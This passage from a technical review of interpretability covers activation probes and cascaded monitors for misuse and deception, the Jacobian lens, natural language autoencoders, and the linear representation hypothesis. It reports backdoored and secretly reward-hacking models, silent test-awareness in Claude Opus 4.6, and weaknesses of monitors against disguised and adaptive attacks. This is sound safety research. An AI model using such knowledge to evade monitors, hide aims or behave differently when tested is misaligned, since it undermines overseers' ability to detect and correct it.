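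Anthropic suspects that training the backdoor into the model may have made this signal unusually strong. The study leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have such a signal. The direction also seems better for reading the model than for controlling it, since Harabor and colleagues could not reliably switch off backdoors with a similar one.

Other probes are meant to detect deception that doesn't depend on a planted trigger. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried standard probes and a version that adds a follow-up question, similar to the templates of Linear Artificial Tomography. Both detected deceptive behaviour well, often better than methods that use only the model's text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking*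 (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task.

A developer can't tell from a probe's AUROC how many false alarms to expect. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches every one of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers of probes for real traffic therefore have to keep false alarms very rare, even if that means missing some attacks.

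### Long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations the guarded model has already computed, and the team estimates that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the second model.

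The difficulty was length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, but training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The simplest probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 in a prompt of a million. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has a similar problem because its weights must still add up to one. The team's MultiMax probe avoids dilution by adding up the highest score from each of several learned directions:

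score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it. The drawback is that a harmless prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to produce a high score. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table gives error rates in per cent. The disguised attacks are ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

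| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, several turns | Missed, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
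| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Windows of ten tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |

The windows handle long prompts almost as well as training on long prompts does. Kramár and colleagues call their best probes comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fair for single requests, long or short. But the selected probe missed about twice as many of the disguised attacks and the multi-turn attacks as Flash did. The team also says its techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

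A monitor can combine a probe with a language model. DeepMind's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, classifies it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

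### A probe as the first filter

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

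Their probe scores each token as Claude writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through. The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. To prevent this, the researchers average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ, and weight each token's loss by that average:

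wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ · crossentropy(label, σ(z̄ₜ))

Low-scoring tokens get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless in both exchanges. In a harmless exchange, a high-scoring token gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. This suits a monitor that can block an answer because of one brief spike in the score.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score combines the two:

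z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to have a classifier read every exchange.

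The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is weaker. Hired testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier cascade without a probe. At the earlier rate, the testers would have found one or two weaknesses, so finding one doesn't show an improvement. The result does suggest that the large saving did not make the system much less safe.

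OpenAI also combines monitors that need few resources with ones that need more. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its models internally, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

### Locating harm in a long session

An AI agent may work for hours and take a single harmful step among hundreds of ordinary ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions, instead of giving each session one label. The probe reads one layer of Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and compresses each activation to 64 numbers. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, so its score reflects earlier messages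 as well as the current token. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%.

The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set would raise an alarm. In new sessions, the probe then found 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the same passages, found 72.7%. But the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The two were nearly equal on whole sessions, where the probe detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The comparison also favours the probe because the probe learned from labels that other language models produced in many steps, while Kimi K3 had one attempt at each passage.

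Probes trained on passages were slightly worse at recognising harmful sessions than probes trained with one label per session but, as the researchers intended, much better at finding where the harm was. Even so, the first alarm came after the first harmful passage in 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, and there was no alarm in another 168. All the monitors became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer.

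On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, however, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same setting, while Kimi K3, judging whole sessions, flagged 0.03%. Language models were also better than the probe at picking out isolated harmful requests when false alarms had to be rare. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how the probe would do against someone trying to evade it.

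### The Jacobian lens

Probes and most steering vectors are made for concepts that someone has already named. Sparse autoencoders don't need a concept named in advance, but the features they produce still need interpreting. Several newer tools produce words directly.

The simplest of these is the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. It fails in early layers because a model may encode the same concept differently at different depths. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for this by measuring how a small change to the earlier activation affects the last layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, one for each pair of coordinates, and the method averages it over 1,000 prompts, over tokens t, and over the current and later tokens t′:

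J = the average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

words(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

U is the model's final matrix, and norm is the usual rescaling before it. The result ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model output each word, now or later. Averaging matters because an activation might promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to "introspect deeply" while counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the representations behind such words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens's top words included "secretly" and "trick".

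The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the model its output is mostly noise. More fundamentally, it finds only what a model is disposed to say. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which changing the lens's representation of Spanish disrupted explicit reports about the language but not automatic processing of it. The lens might therefore miss harmful processing that is automatic. Outsiders can at least test the method, since it needs no training. *JLence* reimplements it on a Mac for open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

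### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. The training data pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers know, for example from an instruction earlier in the conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, the target model gives hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, and the oracle has to name the word from the activations. Oracles can also uncover knowledge that fine-tuning has added to a model, although their training data included no such cases.

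A question can lead an oracle to a wrong answer by suggesting what a plausible one would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request involving electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

A natural language autoencoder asks no question and needs no known answers. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description and computes an activation ĥ. The aim is to minimise the squared error between the two:

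loss = the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received a mid-network activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets and had it summarise what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.

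Joint training follows. For the reconstructor, this is ordinary regression from descriptions to activations. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sample of text, which blocks the usual calculation of gradients. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and each one earns a reward based on the reconstruction:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, so that it continues to write readable text. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

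FVE = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖², with both terms averaged

Always guessing the average activation h̄ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The training takes a lot of compute, a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The method also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it can't be used to read every token of a long session.

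### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For a prompt that mentioned vodka, the method's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared and well before the answer began, as if the model had already classified the user as a Russian speaker. The team then suspected faulty training examples and found some with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

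In another case, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and a separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus recognised tests without saying so. In a blackmail test like the one in the emotion study, Opus declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, they took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.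 On ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50 transcripts), and both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations.

Because one of 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, the measure is sensitive to mistakes. If the grader misread only one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The stronger evidence is that the rate changed as expected, tending to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic and rising or falling when they added or subtracted a steering vector for being tested. The steering result is partly circular, because the verbaliser can read the added vector whether or not the model had otherwise represented the situation as a test. The measure also missed cases. In the blackmail test, its rate was lower than the rate at which Opus openly wrote that it might be in a test.

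In a further test, auditing agents examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. The model had learned from made-up documents about an invented research paper that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and it had been trained to exploit these biases in secret. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this aim without seeing the model's training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. However, the natural language autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours, and the output of one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

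### Fluent explanations that are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the Opus verbaliser described a text about Korean historical records as citing a particular chronicle, which the text didn't cite. Such errors are usually related to the text's subject, which makes them harder to notice. General statements about a text's theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

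Training does not remove the errors, because it rewards descriptions only for how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, whether or not they are true. A description that names the wrong chronicle may still lead the reconstructor close to the right activation. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the writing got worse.

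The two models could also have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so the information seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

It is harder to rule out that the verbaliser, itself a full language model, infers things that the activation suggests but the target model never represented. In the test with the hidden aim, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented paper. That knowledge is useful to an auditor, but because of it, a correct description doesn't prove that the information was in the activation.

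Claims about a text can be compared with the text. For claims about the model's thinking, the best available check is to change the description and see whether behaviour follows. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited description into activations, and the difference between them becomes a steering vector:

v = reconstructor(edited) − reconstructor(original)

When Opus was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. With enough steering, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

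Promoting the word "mouse" could produce the same result, so the researchers ran a second experiment without naming the outcome. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

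## Whether concepts are directions (2023 to November 2026)

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all treat a concept as a direction in activation space. Bartoszcze and colleagues call this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, the theoretical foundation of representation engineering, because the field's methods isolate and change features by linear operations. The methods can be useful even if the hypothesis is only roughly true, but someone who relies on an honesty direction in new situations needs to know where it fails.

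### Four claims under one name

The name covers several claims, and a single formula for an activation expresses most of them:

a = a₀ + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Here a₀ is a baseline, each v is a fixed vector for one concept, and each s measures how strongly the input shows that concept. If activations have this form, a linear probe can read a concept as long as the vectors don't overlap too much. Concepts also combine by addition, and the length of a concept's vector gives its intensity. Hewitt quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who calls these last two claims "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". In Olah's example, the model adds a shorter Monday vector when a text probably mentions Monday but is ambiguous.

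The remaining claim is that adding a concept's vector makes the model express that concept without affecting others. Whether this holds depends on the later layers as well as the activation, so a concept that is easy to read with a probe may still be hard to steer.

The claims can cover all concepts (the strong version) or only some (the weak one). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Which ones count as the same determines whether the angle between two concept vectors is meaningful.

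### Word pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They start from counterfactual pairs, pairs of outputs that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The model's final matrix contains a vector γ(word) for each word (they treat every word as one token). This matrix multiplies an activation λ, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ(word)).

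A concept has a direction g if the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of g for every pair. "Queen" minus "king" must then be parallel to "woman" minus "man". Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = cλ · g

where c is a positive number that depends on the pair. The direction shared by the word pairs is therefore also a linear probe for the concept. It has an advantage over a trained probe, which might learn that French texts are more often about men, if they are, and mix language into its gender direction.

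Steering needs a different vector. Adding u to the activation changes the logarithm above by cu · g, so u should have a positive dot product with the gender direction. It should also have a dot product of zero with the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. If gender has the direction (1,0) and language has (1,1), adding (1,0) raises both scores by 1, while adding (1,−1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged.

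The 45-degree angle between the two directions in this example has no meaning of its own. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all the dot products λ · γ and therefore the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the angles between word vectors. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to trust ordinary cosines and projections.

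Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product between two concept directions with a causal inner product:

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀMg′

Park and colleagues choose M so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In the example, a matrix with the rows (1,−1) and (−1,2) does this. Multiplying the gender direction (1,0) by it gives (1,−1), the vector that steered gender without affecting language. Under suitable conditions, M always turns the direction for reading a concept into the direction for steering it. They estimate M from the model's final matrix, assuming that knowing whether a random word in the vocabulary is French helps little in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman. In LLaMA-2, they found directions for a variety of concepts and used word pairs to make both probes and steering vectors.

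These theorems concern the last activation, just before the final matrix, while most steering is applied in the middle layers and its effects pass through many non-linear steps. The theorems also cover a narrow range of concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of single words represents truthfulness, and that the words in one pair can differ in several concepts. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the formulation doesn't naturally extend to features such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

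*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and other researchers, later extended it to concepts without opposites, representing categories as polytopes (many-dimensional versions of polygons). However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same perpendicular directions and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts this way.

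There is also a theoretical reason to expect concepts to be directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that, in a simplified model of language, next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour linear representations. Gradient descent can also make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense, which would explain why cosine similarity often works even though the training objective does not guarantee that it will.

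### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truth, a concept without word pairs. They assembled simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, along with versions that added "not" or replaced "larger" with "smaller". They recorded LLaMA-2 activations at the end of each statement, where swapping activations between a true and a false statement changed whether the model labeled the statement true or false.

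In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. The two topics have little in common except truth and falsehood. The probes might still have detected how probable a text is, so Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on likely and unlikely endings of non-factual texts. These probes did worse than chance on some statements, particularly where true statements are improbable. For example, the model predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false.

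In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller" statements, and in one layer the directions for city statements and their negations were nearly perpendicular. The 70-billion-parameter model had the same direction for both kinds of number comparison. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions represent a simpler feature, such as whether two names go together, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Training probes on both plain and negated statements improves them because such features cancel out.

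To test whether the model uses these directions, they scaled each one to move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe. They then added it to false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it from true ones, in prompts that asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". With D for the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (D after − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

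An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones.

| Training texts | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
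| Numbers, larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction derived from statements about cities thus largely reversed the model's judgements about Spanish vocabulary, which supports both linear reading and control by addition. However, the direction for probable text in the last row also had a large effect, although it classifies truth poorly. Truth and probability are strongly correlated on the Spanish statements (0.95 in the largest model), so part of the effect in the other rows may also come from probability.

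All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the study cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a truth direction might arise just from learning to predict text. In their training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly because this helped it predict later tokens. They found a similar pattern in pretrained models.

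No truth probe, linear or not, can classify every sentence correctly. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) shows this by adapting Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. The counterexample is a sentence asserting that a particular probe classifies that same sentence as false. The probe is wrong either way, because the sentence is true if the probe classifies it as false and false if the probe classifies it as true. The argument doesn't rule out a probe that works on a narrower set of sentences, such as statements about cities.

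### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned whether each feature lies along a single line. They called a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude, for example, would be reducible if the two were independent. By grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, they found candidates for irreducible features in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, including circles on which the days of the week and the months appear in calendar order.

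They then checked whether models compute with these circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. For day number k, the position on the circle is

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a circle alone is not evidence that a model computes with it.

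Linear probes can still read the circle, since one can recover the cosine of the angle and another the sine. The circle conflicts only with the claim that each concept is represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues agree that the feature is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

For steering, however, a circle makes a straight path look like the wrong one. Halfway along the straight line between Monday and Thursday, an activation would be only 22% as far from the centre as either day, if the seven days are evenly spaced. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, therefore steer along a curve. They average the activations for each day and fit a smooth closed curve σ through the seven averages. To move an activation from its own day, with average c, to a point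 u on the curve, one computes

a′ = a + σ(u) − c

If u is another day, this is an ordinary difference in means. The model's output changed smoothly between days, and distances on the curve matched distances between the resulting output probabilities. The researchers conclude that steering depends on finding the right geometry rather than the right direction.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth change depends on steering close to the output. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, equal steps along the curve had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. They also looked for what the points between days could represent. Time of day was an obvious candidate because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves slightly towards Tuesday. But clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared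 with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long step in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that were ambiguous between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As they became more evenly balanced, the activations stayed near one of the days but moved towards the centre, ending up 21% to 27% closer to it than with a definite day. Olah's Monday example predicts this, so the study supports the claim that length represents intensity, even though it casts doubt on the continuous circle. Weekdays are discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for later work.

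### Positions stored by magnitude

A recurrent network provides a clearer exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. After reading the last symbol, the network had to keep the whole sequence in a single activation h. Giving each symbol-position pair its own direction would take 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions.

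These networks gave each symbol one direction and used its length to mark the position. In simplified form, they store the sequence "a, b, c" as

h = e(a) + 0.1e(b) + 0.01e(c)

The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives "a" as its next input and removes it from h, which leaves "b" as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. To replace the symbol at position j, they add the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for that position. The table gives the percentage of interventions that led to the intended sequence:

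| Dimensions of h | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion intervention also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence that small networks use an onion code is that the linear interventions fail in them, as do probes designed to read all the positions at once.

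Othello-GPT's board representation also looked non-linear until researchers tried different labels, but relabelling is unlikely to help here because the network has to remove one symbol before it can read the next. The hidden state h is still a sum of vectors, but the symbols can't be read from it linearly, and a vector's length represents position instead of intensity. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis for neural networks in general. It is only weak evidence about large language models, because the code suits only sequences that a network recalls in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers.

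### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments from November 2026 use common language models and ordinary steering goals. In one, he trained a single vector v and applied it at four strengths:

a′ = a + αᵢv, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

Each strength steered the model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One task was to write with negative sentiment, which Hewitt chose because the models' ordinary answers are already slightly positive. A larger α produced a different behaviour, whereas it would have produced more of the same behaviour if length meant intensity.

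A feed-forward block can respond to strength in this way. Let s be the activation's score along v. Three neurons using ReLU can compute

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

This is 1 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 2 or 3, so it detects a strength of 1. Other neurons can detect other strengths in the same way. The example shows how such an effect is possible, but not how it arises in the models Hewitt used.

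In the other experiment, the sum of two vectors, each trained for its own task, steered the model towards an unrelated third task and neither of the original two. This contradicts the claim that vectors combine by addition, and is a stronger result than the usual one, in which both effects weaken.

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, making the desired outputs more likely while limiting other changes to the model's output probabilities. The search can adjust thousands of coordinates in an activation, so such vectors may exist even if the model never produces anything like them by itself. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

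He anticipates the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural and replies that averages of activations and sparse autoencoder directions are no more natural. Trained vectors also steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

The reply is convincing about control. A developer who trains a steering vector gets an optimised vector, and testing it at one strength doesn't show what it will do at another. But what a model represents when nobody steers it is a separate question, and there "natural" can mean that the model itself produces the vector, at that length, on ordinary text. The vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream meet most of this definition. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.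 This is evidence for stable directions, though they varied the layer and not the strength.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

If several different vectors have the same effect, success at steering can't show which of them the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always the case. For a small steering strength, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

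change = αJv

where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to each coordinate of the activation. If J maps some other vector v₀ to zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and the two vectors can't be told apart by their outputs. In a two-dimensional model whose output ignores the second coordinate, (1,0) and (1,5) would steer identically.

The argument is sound if such a v₀ exists, but J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to make no difference on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated J's null space, the set of vectors it maps to zero, from directions in which activations hardly vary, rather than measuring it. They acknowledge that they haven't shown these directions to be the same as the null space.

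Researchers tested five traits, such as formality, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from the difference in means and from principal component analysis also gave similar trait scores, even when they pointed in quite different directions. But two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar scores. In another test, differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

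The model's output scores also contradict the idea that the perpendicular vectors have no effect. Steering with v plus a perpendicular vector of the same length, instead of v alone, changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had in the first place. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores more. But a random vector of that length is about 1.41 times as far from v as v plus a perpendicular vector is, so adding the perpendicular vector should change the scores about 0.71 times as much as the replacement does, even if J had no null space. For Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, but this would also be expected if v affects the output more than a random vector does.

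The experiments therefore show that trait classifiers miss large changes in the output, not that different vectors have identical effects. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested whether steering vectors match a model's own representations, using 950 concepts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should give the feature for that concept. Across four steering methods and five layers, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The mismatch may come from the autoencoder's features or their labels as well as from the steering vectors, but the steering methods and the autoencoder clearly don't find the same directions.

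### Tests that could settle more of it

Testing the claim about intensity requires concepts that come in degrees, such as temperature or colour. Researchers could check whether the activation gets longer along a fixed direction as the degree rises in ordinary text. They could then set it to intermediate lengths at an early layer and see whether the output changes by the same degrees. Steering near the output is not enough, given what Gupta and colleagues found. To test addition, researchers could record activations on texts that show one concept, another, or both, and compare the sum of the two separate vectors with the vector for both.

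Researchers could run a similar check on Hewitt's vectors by testing whether activations on ordinary text ever come near the points his vectors move them to. If they never do, his experiments show a weakness of steering more than a fact about the model's own concepts. If they do, and the model's behaviour there matches his results, the claims about intensity and addition also fail in normal use.

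Researchers would have to sample concepts at random to learn how often the hypothesis holds. They picked truth, sentiment and weekdays because these concepts seemed likely to have a simple structure. The weak version already has good support, but one well-tested exception in a large transformer would refute the strong version for large transformers. A random sample would also show how much of steering's unreliability comes from behaviours without a coherent direction, which is the explanation that *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) proposes.

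## Small models and the effect of model size (2022 to November 2026)

A network's size can affect how it stores information as well as how much it stores. Csordás and colleagues found that linear interventions worked in their wide recurrent networks but failed in their narrow ones. This is a reason to check whether findings from language models with 7 billion parameters also hold for models with 1 billion.

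### Often used, seldom compared

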